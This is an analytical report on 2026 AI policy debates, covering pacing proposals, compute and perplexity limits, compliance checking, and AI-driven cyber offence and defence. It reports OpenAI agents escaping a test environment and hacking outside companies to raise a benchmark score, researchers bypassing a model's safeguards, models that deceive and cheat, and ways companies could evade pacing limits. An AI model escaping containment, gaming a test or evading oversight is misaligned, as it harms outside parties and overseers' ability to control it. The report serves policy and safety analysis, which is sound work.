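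Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about the harm restrictions can do. In the 1990s, the American government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government action more extraordinary if it comes before any demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They object less to milder steps, such as voluntary tests before release, which can give defenders extra time.

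The history of computer security only partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Early worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites before defences caught up. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could cause another such period, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are at real risk. By their own theory, these organisations will take the longest to adopt AI for defence. The rise in hacking in 2026 makes this more urgent. In Krugman (2026), *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*, the analyst Azhar says AI has created "a new regime" through its ability to find software flaws and chain them together.

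Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can delay wide access to a capability by only a few months, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones closely. If a hospital needs two years to secure its systems, three extra months help little unless somebody also speeds up the work. This favours spending on defence, provided governments do spend. They admit that Washington has done little even about transparency and outside audits, which both sides support, and blame procedures that let too many people block a decision. They explain how resilience could work, but give less reason to expect it in time.

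### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September he predicted that even automating every task in most desk jobs would cause no sudden break. AI would take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people would keep the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason AI could not learn this work too, since companies can pay people to record themselves working and train models on the recordings.

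Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He worries about a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without human oversight, and he considers this a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. His position overlaps with the case for pacing on this one point.

Narayanan had warned that automating work does not necessarily speed up progress. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against his view. But METR measured progress by benchmark scores, which he and Kapoor consider a poor guide to usefulness.

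In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will test, among other things, how close AI is to improving itself. In the researchers' first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written on open-ended research questions. AI has meanwhile solved a Millennium Prize problem, so success on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to research where people must judge what is worth doing. The researchers plan to repeat the trials with newer models.

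### What evidence could settle the dispute

Slow change so far does little to settle whether AI is like earlier technologies. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike those technologies. The observations below would be better evidence for deciding between the two views.

| Subject | Evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor | Evidence against their critics |
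|---|---|---|
| Software | Companies build and run major products with almost no engineers | AI writes nearly all code for years, but companies still need many engineers |
| Hospitals and courts | They hand over important decisions within months of a new capability | They still take years after AI has proved reliable |
| AI research | Progress keeps accelerating as people leave the process | AI does nearly every task, but progress barely speeds up |
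| Forecasting | AI clearly beats teams of trained people at predicting elections | AI stays level with them as models improve |
| Attacks | Damage keeps growing even where defenders use the best AI | Damage falls once defenders use the same tools |

The answers could be mixed. If jobs change slowly but attacks spread quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy but too optimistic about relying on resilience.

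## The case for slowing development until safeguards exist

Some safeguards can't be sped up much. If one of these will be late, the remaining option is to delay the dangerous capability. In the earlier hypothetical, where the vaccine came six months too late, delaying the capability by six months would close the gap.

Supporters of pacing want companies and governments to be able to create such delays. Most focus on automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because it could bring many dangerous capabilities forward at once.

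### The July 2026 letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. They had hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden".

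A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

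More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. In an early count quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence that senior researchers are concerned, but weak evidence of what most employees think.

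The signatories did not define pacing or say which work would slow down, by how much, who would decide, or what would have to happen before normal development resumed. Mowshowitz thinks they were deliberately vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, found the wording too soft for a technology that some experts think has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation.

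### The evidence for the letter's claims

In August the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response.

The claim about automation has the most support, though much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. In one Anthropic trial on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time improved it by 23%.

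Automation may also fail to speed up progress much. When IFP wrote its report, Anthropic's benchmarks showed faster improvement, but independent ones from the research group Epoch AI did not. METR's October assessment of Anthropic has since strengthened the case that progress is accelerating.

The risks are harder to measure. IFP describes three:

- Attackers could gain new biological or cyber abilities before anyone has built the defences.
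- Developers could lose control of models whose behaviour they already struggle to monitor.
- One company could keep far more capable models than anyone else has, and use them to gain economic or political power.

The July breach is direct evidence that developers can lose control of current models, although it did little damage. The danger from a concentration of power is more speculative.

IFP relies mostly on reasoning to support its claim that pacing is a good response. It argues that the outcome depends on how governments do it, and that having no plan is also risky. If a serious accident happened before governments had a plan, frightened politicians might ban new data centres altogether, which would also block useful AI.

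### Conditional pacing

IFP proposes an if-then rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI R&D could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, making its models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

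Suppose the threshold were AI-run research that achieved a year's normal progress in a month. A company that reached it might receive a government contract to use some of its computers to find flaws in hospital software instead of training a successor. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Anthropic's Mythos brought a large jump in hacking ability, and IFP wants to keep such jumps from coming every day.

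The idea of agreeing in advance when to stop is older than the letter. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI developers based on tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

A conditional rule can attract people who disagree about the future, since anyone who doubts that AI will accelerate should expect its threshold never to be reached. But nobody has agreed on the thresholds yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to draft them, and does not think current automation justifies pacing. If progress became as fast as the signatories fear, officials might have only weeks between the warning and the danger, so they would need to settle most of the details beforehand.

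For policies worth adopting now, IFP sets five criteria:

1. They target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.
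5. They don't create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for measures that help however AI develops. IFP's 23 recommendations include better cyber defence, protection against disease and more technical expertise in government. Better defences would also raise the level of AI capability at which pacing is needed, because a country with well-protected hospitals can tolerate more capable AI.

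### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Under their proposal, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide.

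The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence argue that companies are already losing control of their models and should not be allowed to build much more powerful ones. Common Dreams quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Supporters of a ban also want developers to prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it. The AI Safety Newsletter describes an earlier statement, signed by over 50,000 people including five Nobel laureates, that called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The bill appears stricter, since *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes its ban as permanent.

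The bill's definition is a serious weakness. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The best current models already match people on many tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers products in everyday use. The definition would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This category is much narrower, but nobody has a reliable test for it.

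The bill also fails IFP's third criterion, because a pause would be expensive if the risks turned out to be small. Its supporters can reply that cost matters less when a mistake might be impossible to undo. By December 2026 the bill had not become law.

### What company leaders and staff want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects a ban but now wants to slow AI development. When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time, because studying the weak models of the day to learn about the risks of powerful ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks one or two extra years of work on making AI do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved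 as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have almost the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay at the same time.

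Axios reported in November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. Others thought the problem could be fixed.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

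### Choosing what to limit

A speed limit needs something to measure. In November, Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

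Researchers often convert a model's loss, *L*, into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing between ten equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to 0.2, the perplexity falls to 5. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

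Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), sees drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on falling loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

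Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

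They also warn about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused during a slowdown. If researchers keep finding better training methods, a company could apply them all at once when the limit ends, or a rival could steal them. The three still support Pachocki's proposal because they think even an imperfect limit would provide more time, and companies could improve it as problems appeared.

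Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which the share of computing power used this way falls from 66% to 20%. It is hard to decide which work should count towards the limit, because a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its usefulness. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather define this work too broadly than too narrowly, because companies will have an incentive to relabel what they do.

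### Checking compliance

Dean and Larsen describe how an outsider could check a company's use of computing power:

1. The company logs every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data.
2. Staff and AI tools sort the jobs by whether they help to improve capabilities.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of the projects it counted as harmless.
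4. An independent auditor checks the records.

A company could still rent computers elsewhere or misclassify its research. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to evade, but estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic has taken some early steps. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for AI's share of the company's research, the oversight of its agents and its use of computing power.

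Within one country, courts can punish companies that lie. Agreements between rival countries are harder to enforce, because neither side wants to show the other its models. With current technology, governments would probably need large-scale inspections or would have to shut data centres down. IFP describes less intrusive methods:

- Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that show what kind of work its computers are doing.
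- Secure components in chips could confirm how somebody used them without revealing the data.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match the records.
- A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether a company had broken the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The methods also don't work on a data centre that nobody has declared. Intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones with satellite images and records of chip sales, much as they track nuclear material. One precedent is Project Vela, an American programme to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests. IFP wants similar research for AI, test clusters costing tens of millions of dollars, and contests in which teams try to break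 a mock agreement without being caught.

A slowdown may be getting harder to enforce because training needs less computation. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) suggests that computer clusters too small for governments to monitor may soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would still occupy roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak speed. That is hard to hide today, but better training methods will keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

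### Rivals, lost benefits and large companies

Each AI company might prefer that everyone slow down, but still gain by racing ahead whatever the others do. This is why the letter's signatories asked for government help. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also break competition law. A national rule would solve much of this problem at home, but it would not bind China.

IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the frontier by about eight months. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up in 16 months, and the slowdown would have delayed the American frontier by only eight. The gap might close more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, but the year or two that Amodei wants is still longer than the current lead.

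Amodei and IFP would use chip export controls to extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a shared limit on development.

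A slowdown also harms patients if it delays medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP replies that moving computing power from research to applications could bring some benefits sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion also implies that a slowdown would do less harm. If hospitals take ten years to make good use of a new model, delaying its release by six months matters less than speeding up adoption.

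New rules might also protect the largest companies from competition, because a small developer may be unable to afford embedded evaluators and detailed computing records. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Among frontier companies, the effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. A common ceiling on capability would let weaker companies catch up. If every company could instead use 20% of its computing power to advance capabilities, one with a million chips would still have ten times as many for this work as one with 100,000.

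A delay protects people only if somebody uses it to build the missing safeguards. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. This would make slowing down more affordable for companies, but governments would still have to fund safeguards such as stockpiling vaccines and repairing hospital computers.

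## How much time defenders get: the case of cyber attacks

Cyber security is the best available test of the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a new capability becomes widely available. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and let selected defenders use it first. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of a model that may be about as good at hacking. In the months between, defenders found far more flaws than they fixed.

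### The head start

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release it to the public. It let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model to search their own software and the open-source code that much of the internet relies on (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

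The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

When Anthropic updated *Project Glasswing* (2026) in May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

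OpenAI has a similar programme, described in *Daybreak* (2026). It includes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders that refuses fewer security requests, and Patch the Planet, which helps the maintainers of open-source projects. Security experts check each finding and prepare a fix before it reaches a maintainer. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week. By autumn, the *Daybreak* page listed 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and others who could not easily pay.

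### The US government steps in

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber security. It set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers could involve the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licences.

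A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with Mythos-level ability and strong safeguards. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

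The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because weaker models found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

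The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

There is little sign that the June controls gave defenders more time. They did not affect models that people had already downloaded, and they took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer. The Commerce Department said it could bring the controls back, so a German hospital that relied on an American model for security would have to plan for another sudden loss of access.

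### How quickly open-weight models catch up

IFP used past trends to estimate the eight-month lag for Chinese and open-weight models. In August, it forecast that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. That would leave the United States about four months to prepare.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached the same eight-month figure by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April. CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of a correct answer is

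*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI then estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI also scores models on a point scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

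The estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. But the estimate covers five fields, including mathematics and natural science, and a model could lag less in hacking than in the others.

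*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber skills. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from seven months earlier on the networks. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it had only a few simulated networks.

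Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek, and may not need the best model if the weaker one sometimes succeeds.

AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate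 way through, so this result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyber attacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's October article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

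The weights appeared almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the two models are equally good at hacking, IFP's forecast was right, and its eight-month lag was about a month too long. The large rise in Kimi's score makes equal ability plausible, but a single test score can't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro could sustain a long attack as well as Mythos Preview. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulation in six of ten attempts.

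### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

IFP also estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a similar figure, using the same kind of time horizon as METR. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It then calculated the length of task each model could complete with 80% reliability. In February, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

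If open-weight models are *L* months behind and task length doubles every *T* months, then by the time an open-weight model matches today's frontier, the frontier will have moved on by a factor of

2^(*L* / *T*)

With IFP's figures, this is 2^(8/5), or about 3. For example, when anyone can download a model that completes one-hour hacking tasks, the best closed models will complete about three-hour tasks.

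The table shows how much the result depends on the estimates. The lags of four and seven months come from AISI. The slowest doubling time, 5.7 months, comes from a Lyptus Research test with ten security professionals, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Lag of open-weight models | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 5.7 months |
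|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | 2.8 times | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 8 months | 3.3 times | 3.0 times | 2.6 times |

These factors measure the length of tasks, and three times the length does not mean three times the damage. The factors may also be too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much because both models were near the limit of what its test could measure. Only six of the test's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

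The lag determines how long a hospital has to prepare for attackers with Mythos-level tools, and the doubling time determines how soon it must prepare for attackers with better ones. If the hospital needs the full eight months to fix the flaws Mythos Preview could find, it will then have to start on those that a model three times as capable can find. A one-off repair programme is therefore not enough. Fast growth also helps defenders who can use the newest models, since they can search for flaws with better tools than most attackers have.

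### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Seven months is plenty of time to fix a single flaw. In May, the average serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch. Researchers who find a flaw usually publish the details about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If a flaw was found on 7 April, the software's maintainers might have patched it by 21 April, and users would have had until early June to install the patch before the details were published. That is five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

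The difficulty is the number of flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures below are from 2 November, two days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Findings reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Flaws those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
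| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they had received. In May the share was 14%, counting only serious flaws, so six months of work had not reduced the backlog. The share of real flaws that have been patched is probably higher, because some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, and some of the 3,225 reports that had no outside check will be false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if many users never install it.

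Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. OpenAI cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Many developers also have to sort through false AI-generated reports from other people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster because they do not have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation to read a report and agree to a change. Business customers of Anthropic used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patch the Planet tries to give open-source maintainers some of the same advantage by sending them finished patches, and maintainers have accepted about 69% of those it produced.

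Installing patches is a separate problem that better AI models do less to solve. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on, and its staff have to know which machines need it. Anthropic therefore recommends measures that protect an organisation even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor login and detailed records of network activity.

### Repairing code on a larger scale

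IFP proposes a three-year national programme called Operation Patchlight, which would give AI security tools and free computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure. It would extend what Glasswing and Daybreak already do. The programme would need to pay for people as well as AI, because Anthropic's figures show that finding more flaws adds little protection while thousands of earlier reports are still waiting.

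Rewriting old software in a safer language could remove many flaws at once. Languages such as C let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, or use memory it has already given up. Attackers can sometimes use these mistakes to take control of a computer. Rust prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns written code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that might make them. Roughly two thirds of the flaws for which Anthropic has published a standard public record are memory mistakes like these.

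IFP's "Great Refactor" would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. Rust wouldn't prevent every flaw. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that a browser would accept as genuine. The library checked certificates incorrectly, a mistake a programmer could also make in Rust. Translation can also introduce new errors, and users still have to install the new version.

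Machine-checked proofs offer a stronger guarantee than tests because they can cover every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the reasoning. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, which is how the flaw in FFmpeg survived five million runs. Writing machine-checked proofs used to be extremely slow. Researchers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

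In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover other kinds of mistake, such as giving the wrong person access to a file. Still, proofs for 123 libraries in one project suggest that cost will no longer limit this method to a few small, critical programs.

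| Defence | What it does | Time needed | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted patching | Fixes known flaws one at a time | About two weeks for a serious flaw, plus installation | 629 known patches from Anthropic's open-source reports, and 458 accepted through Patch the Planet |
| Rewriting in Rust | Prevents most memory mistakes | Until about 2030 under IFP's proposal | A proposal for a national programme |
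| Machine-checked proofs | Rule out particular mistakes within stated limits | Formerly 20 person-years for seL4, now much less | Proofs for 123 libraries |

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By February, when Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence, AI companies had reported that criminals and government-linked groups were using AI in cyber attacks. By autumn, public agencies could see the effect in the number of attacks.

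On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to closed models from illicit resellers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* adds that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the agency did not consider them new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

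Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, up nearly eightfold from spring, when there were fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but nobody has counted how many. The number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports, because a single attack on a company that stores data for others can produce many reports.

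On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

The rise began before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so attackers did not wait for an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview. Weaker models were enough against organisations with poor security, and illicit resellers gave some attackers access to closed models with no lag. Estimates of when open-weight models will match the frontier are useful for planning, but serious harm can start months earlier.

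### Replacing the internet's encryption

Also on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* describes no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

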